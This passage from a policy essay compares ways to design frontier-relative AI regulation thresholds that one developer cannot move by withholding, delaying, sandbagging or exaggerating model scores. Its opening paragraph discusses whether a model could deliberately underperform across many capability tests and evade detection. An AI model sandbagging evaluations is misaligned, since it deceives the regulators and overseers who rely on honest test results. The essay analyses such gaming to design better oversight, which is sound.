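The figure falls to 11% with methods that would reveal the skill only half the time. Varied tests also help. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that large-scale sandbagging would be very hard to disguise across as many different tests as Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview. He adds that a model could still pass them all if it had learned a suitable strategy during training and nobody had noticed.

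Even if every developer cooperates fully, a regulator can't be certain which model is the most capable. It can identify the highest capability that any model has demonstrated, and be confident that the actual frontier is at least that high. But to rule out a better model, it would need an upper limit on the ability of every other model, which tests can't provide.

The regulator also has to put the same effort into every candidate. Suppose model A scores 169 and model B scores 166. The regulator suspects B of sandbagging and gives it further training, and B then scores 171. The regulator can't yet rank B above A, because A might reach 173 with the same training. Since models that aren't sandbagging also improve with training, a regulator that gave further training only to the suspects would tend to rank them too high.

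The AI Act raises a similar problem when a provider argues that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. A low score supports that argument only as far as the Commission trusts the effort behind it. The most serious error would be to accept a score far below the best model's ability. Suppose the best model's true score is 180 but the regulator records 155, and the next-best model scores 168. If the rule covers models within 10 points of the highest recorded score, the threshold is 158 and the rule does not cover the best model.

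## Rules that are harder for one developer to move

Better testing helps only with models that a regulator can reach. Lawmakers can also write the rule so that a hidden or false score does less damage. The four-developer example can be used to compare eight ways to do this. A's best public model scores 150 and its unreleased one 160, while B, C and D score 147, 141 and 138. If the threshold is 10 points below the top score, it is 140 when only public models count and 150 when A's unreleased model also counts. The rule therefore covers B and C only if A keeps that model secret.

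### The second-best developer's score

A rule could use the second-best developer as its reference instead of the best. Similarly, in some auctions the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so they can't lower the price by bidding a little less. The rule would have to rank developers rather than models, because otherwise one developer could take the top two places with two of its models.

With public models only, the reference is then B's 147. A margin of 7 points keeps the threshold at 140, where it was before.

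Suppose again that C claims to have a model that scores 165, but this time the claim is false. The original threshold would rise to 155. Under the new rule, A's model becomes the second best, so the reference rises only to 150 and the threshold to 143. C's public model still falls below the threshold, but A's and B's do not. A single false claim can raise the reference no higher than the leader's real score. This limit is weaker when the leader is far ahead. For example, if the regulator also knew about A's score of 160, C's claim would raise the reference from 147 to 160.

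The design protects less against withholding. If A's best public model scores 143 instead of 150, the second-best score falls from 147 to 143, while the highest score falls only from 150 to 147. A leader that discloses nothing lowers the highest score by its lead over the second developer, and the second-best score by the gap between the second and the third. The highest score drops 3 points and the second-best 6 if only public models count, or 13 and 6 if A's secret model also counts. The second-best score is therefore the safer reference when one developer is far ahead, but not when the leaders are close together.

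It removes A's influence in the original example. A is in first place with or without its secret model, so the reference is 147 either way, and A can't burden B and C by hiding the model or free them by reporting it. Nobody could learn anything about A's secret from the published threshold, either. But B gains influence, because it can now hold the reference down by hiding a better model of its own.

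Luck also affects the second-highest score less than the top score. With five equally good models and errors of 3 points, the top score is about 3.5 points too high on average, and the second-highest is about 1.5 points too high.

The burden falls on developers in the middle, who stay covered until two companies have moved well ahead of them. A threshold of 140 is 20 points below A's real best. Few people in AI policy support the idea so far, and smaller developers would probably oppose it.

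### A reference that never falls

A rule could prevent the reference from going down. If A withdrew its public model, the regulator would still use 150. But the unreleased model has never been on record, so the rule can't preserve its score.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies the same principle to fixed thresholds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and its thresholds for revenue and spending, but could not lower them. The thresholds would be reviewed at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees in July. It may go no further. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cites sources who thought only a Senate bill then in preparation had a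 chance before 2027.

Companies below a threshold would know that it could not later drop to cover them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, instead calls for a compute threshold that the government can lower. The post has a point, since the bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which normally justify a lower compute threshold, but allows only increases. States could not fill the gap, because the bill would also stop them from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

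A capability threshold is less likely to need lowering, since models keep improving, but it may be based on a score that was too high. If the regulator accepted C's claim of 165 and later found it false, a strict ban on decreases would leave the threshold at 155. At 14 points a year, real models would need about 13 months to get from 150 to 165. So the ban needs an exception for scores that the regulator can show were wrong, and another for changes in the scale, because indices like Epoch AI's shift when new results come in.

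### A published schedule

Congress could instead write future thresholds into the law, for example starting at 140 and rising by 14 points a year. A could then announce or hide anything without affecting its rivals. C's model would drop out of the rule after about four weeks and B's after six months, and both companies could plan for those dates.

A schedule also avoids slow rulemaking. An American agency that wants to change a definition normally has to publish a proposal, collect comments, respond to them and publish a final version. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that this takes several months to several years, and White House review of major rules typically adds several months. If the process took 18 months, the frontier would move 21 points in that time.

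But somebody has to choose the starting point and the slope, and past secrecy distorts both. Suppose the best recorded score was 136 a year ago. With A's public model at 150, progress looks like 14 points a year, but it would be 24 if the secret model were counted.

| What the regulator knows | Threshold now | Yearly rise | Threshold in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's public model only | 140 | 14 | 154 |
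| A's unreleased model as well | 150 | 24 | 174 |

The gap starts at 10 points and doubles within a year. A longer record reduces the error. If the best score three years ago was 108, the two slopes are 14 and about 17 points a year, and the gap after a year is 13 points. If developers always hid their models for the same length of time, the slope would be roughly right and only the starting point would be too low.

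The larger problem is that forecasts can be wrong. If progress stopped, the threshold would pass A's public model in under nine months and the rule would cover nobody. If the pace of progress doubled, the threshold would be 24 points below the frontier after a year. METR found that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so doubling is realistic. Lawmakers could keep the threshold at least 5 points below the best verified score, though that would give the leading developer back some of its influence.

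*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments on a draft of California's frontier AI report, supports predictable reviews with consistent timelines because sudden changes make it hard for companies to plan. It also supports letting regulators make quick updates between reviews when necessary, which a rigid schedule would prevent.

The three-month reference period that Kumar and Manning describe is a compromise. It follows the frontier more closely than a longer schedule does, and the leader gains less from a short delay than it would with six-monthly updates. In the earlier estimate, waiting two days to miss a six-monthly update cost A about $6 million and saved it about the same amount. With quarterly updates the saving falls to $3 million, so A would lose money by waiting.

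### Confidential reports with penalties

None of these designs reveals A's secret model. A duty to report unreleased models could, if the penalties were high enough.

The FRONTIER Act would create part of such a system. "Large" frontier developers would have to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal models, normally every three months. A frontier-relative rule would also need test scores, which the bill doesn't require.

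The bill's definition of "large" leaves a gap. A developer counts as large only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years as well as at least $1 billion in AI spending. A company that kept all its models to itself and sold nothing would not have to send the summaries, however much it spent, though it would still have to report serious safety incidents.

The penalty is up to $1 million a day for each violation, or up to $91 million for hiding one model for a quarter. Whether that deters secrecy depends on what the rule requires. When the rule required only reports and risk assessments, A gained at most $8 million from secrecy, so a 9% chance of being caught would deter it. When the rule banned rivals' releases for three months, A gained $165 million, so it would still come out $74 million ahead if it were certain to be caught, unless the government could prove several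 violations at once.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes penalties that are tied to a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue would be $680 million at its third-quarter rate. The expected cost of a penalty that size would exceed the $165 million gain if the chance of being caught were above 24%.

Catching violators would be harder. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the FRONTIER Act for creating a place to send reports without giving the government power to subpoena documents, and for omitting the whistleblower protections of an earlier draft. The bill's specific ban on false statements covers only the public reports that accompany a release, though knowingly lying to a federal agency is generally a crime anyway. The very largest developers, of which the post estimates there are about five,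 would face a stronger check because they would have to give a licensed outside organisation access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

### A fixed floor

Honest reporting has a side effect under the original rule: A's disclosure frees B and C, although their models are no less dangerous than before. Lawmakers can prevent this with a fixed floor G, a level of capability at which a model stays covered however far ahead the leaders are:

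T = min(F − m, G)

Suppose G is 145. With only public models on record, the threshold is still 140. If A discloses its secret model, the threshold rises to 145 instead of 150, which frees only C and leaves B covered.

However, the frontier soon rises so far above the floor that the threshold stops moving. This happens when the best recorded model passes 155 and F − m passes 145, which takes about four months if the frontier starts at 150 and rises 14 points a year. After that, the threshold is fixed and the rule covers more models every year, which is the problem that frontier-relative rules were supposed to solve.

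Attaching different duties to the two thresholds would work better. Models near the frontier could undergo broad testing for abilities that nobody has foreseen. A specific test for one danger, such as breaking into a hardened network unaided, could define the floor. More models would cross the floor over time, but each would need only the safeguards against that danger. Whether C needed them would depend only on C's model.

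Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the sharpest criticism of such triggers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that if a dangerous property brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for it, and the public currently depends on developers to look. They add that such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which ones matter. They don't rule out a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but they want lawmakers to be cautious.

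Arnold and Bernardo are more favourable to capability tests. They would use training compute as a first filter and the tests as a complement, since capabilities track risk more closely. This also answers part of the objection if the filter decides who has to run the tests. A developer can't avoid the floor by declining to run tests that the law requires, although it could still run them badly.

### A reference model named by the regulator

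Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a scoring method for the AI Act that relies on a reference model, which the authority chooses on legal, policy and risk grounds. That choice could stand until a set review date. In the example, the regulator might choose C's model and cover every model that scores at least 141. The rule would then cover A, B and C without a margin, and nothing A released or hid would change the threshold until the review.

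A threshold set by a named model can also stay in use when tests change. When a benchmark saturates, the regulator can run the same model on a new one and use that score as the threshold. An open-weight model suits this purpose best because the regulator can keep its own copy, whereas the maker of a closed model could alter or retire it.

At the review, however, the regulator has to decide whether the reference model still marks the edge of the leading group, and a secret model would mislead it just as before. A developer can also time its announcements around the review date, and every company near the line has a reason to lobby over which model the regulator picks.

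Lawmakers may want to leave the details of defining thresholds and measuring models for later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation for doing this. The proposal gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law.

In the United States, vague instructions to a regulator also invite lawsuits. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of a law on the efficiency of "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The department won under the practice of judicial deference to agencies, which *Loper Bright* has since ended. Congress would therefore be wise to state expressly that the regulator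 may name a model and replace it.

Permission to make updates can also be too narrow. An agency that could update only a compute threshold could not respond to a breakthrough that didn't involve compute. Arnold and Bernardo suggest limiting updates with a purpose clause. One of their examples would restrict coverage to models that are the most advanced so far "in at least one domain" or that substantially increase a named risk. The first criterion is relative to the frontier, so a regulator that relied on it would still have to find out who was ahead.

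### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid ranking models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the test could use spending on compute instead.

Suppose developer A spends $12 billion a year, B $8 billion, C $3 billion and D $400 million. The rule covers A, B and C regardless of what any of them discloses. A cannot change C's duties by withholding, delaying, sandbagging or boasting, because those duties depend on C's own financial accounts.

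Another advantage is that the group of companies with that much money changes more slowly than the list of best models, so the law needs fewer updates. The law can also deal with risks that don't belong to any one model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm. It doesn't have to define when a new model begins to exist, because a covered developer could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using, including models it never sells.

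The obvious way for a developer to cheat is to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' figures together and counts spending regardless of how it is classified in the accounts.

A more serious weakness is that the rule misses dangerous models that are cheap to build, such as one scoring 165 that D secretly builds with its $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. A compute threshold can fail in the same way. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that California's SB 53 would not capture DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

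Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They argue that the special problems of advanced models come from the models themselves rather than from their developers, who vary considerably. Most laws and bills use both kinds of threshold.

| Rule | Training compute | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | Over $1 billion a year in AI research and development |
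| SB 53, large developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development |

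Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 reaches about five to eight companies. Anthropic's lower compute threshold has drawn more opposition. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks objected in October that a bill Anthropic had drafted, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, would eventually cover much smaller startups. If the bill keeps the size test from the June proposal, it would cover only startups with at least $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, which few people would call small. Sacks may still be right eventually, if ordinary AI companies grow to that size.

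Spending can also overstate danger. A company that spends $2 billion on poor models has the same duties as A. The rule also can't support a duty that depends on who is ahead, because it doesn't identify the leader.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A rule can also discourage a developer from withholding evidence by assuming that the evidence is unfavorable. If C says its model is below the threshold but won't hand over the full results, the regulator treats the model as covered. The AI Act already puts the burden on providers above its compute threshold to show that their model is an exception. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose letting the regulator's score replace the developer's when it is better, which would have a similar effect.

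The presumption should apply only to the developer that is withholding. If A refused to report its secret model and the regulator assumed a score of 165, the threshold would rise to 155, which would exempt A's rivals and A's own public model. The regulator should instead treat the secret model as covered and leave it out of the reference. The rule covers A anyway, so this does little to punish it, and penalties are still necessary.

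The presumption is more useful when a duty depends on a developer's lead. Suppose again that A must wait whenever it is 10 points ahead. If A hides its results, the regulator presumes that A has that lead, so A must wait. If B hides its results, the regulator presumes that B is close behind, so A may proceed. B then gains nothing by hiding a strong model, and if it is far behind, it has a reason to prove it.

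Some developers have good reasons for not sharing evidence, such as customers' privacy or a government contract, and a small company may never have kept the records. A trusted evaluator could inspect sensitive material without copying it. Arnold and Bernardo describe exemptions that a developer could claim for itself, a third party could certify, or the regulator would have to approve. The less demanding of these would suit small companies. For severe measures, the government should probably bear the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, but the Secretary must justify the order at a hearing.

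### How the designs compare

The table shows what one developer can do to its rivals' duties under each design.

| Design | Withholding | Delay | Sandbagging | Exaggerated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, for comparison | Lowers the reference by up to the leader's lead | Keeps it low until the next update | Same as withholding | Raise it without limit |
| Second-best developer | Lowers it by up to the gap between second and third | Same gap, until the next update | Same as withholding | Raise it to the leader's real score at most |
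| Never falls | Works only if the model was never on record | Still works | Works on a first score, not a later one | Last until the regulator corrects them |
| Published schedule | No effect until the next schedule | No effect until then | No effect until then | No effect until then |
| Confidential reports | Risks a penalty | Fails if models count from first use | Still works unless the regulator retests | Still work unless the regulator checks |
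| Fixed floor | Can't affect models above the floor | Same | Same | Same |
| Named reference model | No effect until the review | Pays only near the review date | No effect until the review | No effect until the review |
| Spending or compute | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Reversed burden | Counts against the developer that withholds | Counts against it once evidence is due | Works unless the regulator finds a better score | Little effect |

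A developer can still change its *own* duties by sandbagging whenever the design tests its models, or by hiding expenses when the rule is based on spending.

Several of the designs make up for one another's faults, so a combined rule could have four parts:

- Any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI must report the scores of all its models every quarter, including internal ones, with penalties tied to revenue.
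- Outside testing is compulsory for any model within 7 points of the second-best developer's verified score. The regulator updates this reference quarterly and lowers it only to correct an error.
- Safeguards are compulsory for any model at or above a fixed floor, here 145.
- If a developer withholds evidence about a model, the regulator treats that model as covered but leaves it out of the reference.

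With the spending figures above, A, B and C have to report and D does not. The other duties work out as follows.

| What happens | Reference | Testing threshold | Must have outside testing | Must have safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | 147 | 140 | A, B and C | A and B |
| A hides the model that scores 160 | 147 | 140 | A, B and C | A and B |
| A also withdraws the one that scores 150 from sale | 147 | 140 | A, B and C | A and B |
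| C claims 165 without proof | 147 | 140 | A, B and C | A and B |
| C sandbags and scores 136 | 147 | 140 | A and B | A and B |
| B builds a model that scores 161 | 160 | 153 | A and B | A and B |

A's secrecy no longer affects B or C, because the second-best reference makes the 160 model irrelevant to them and the ban on decreases deals with the withdrawal. C can escape outside testing by sandbagging, but it still has to report every quarter, which gives the regulator more chances to notice. In the last row, C legitimately loses its testing duty because two rivals are now far ahead of it. B's older model, at 147, no longer needs outside testing either, but it keeps its safeguards.

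The combination still fails in some cases. If A had hidden both of its best models before the regulator first set the reference, and its best disclosed model scored 143, the threshold would start at 136 and D would need outside testing too. If D spent $400 million a year and built a model that scored 165, it would have no duty to report the model. Lowering the spending limit to $300 million would cover D, along with other small companies that have nothing to hide.
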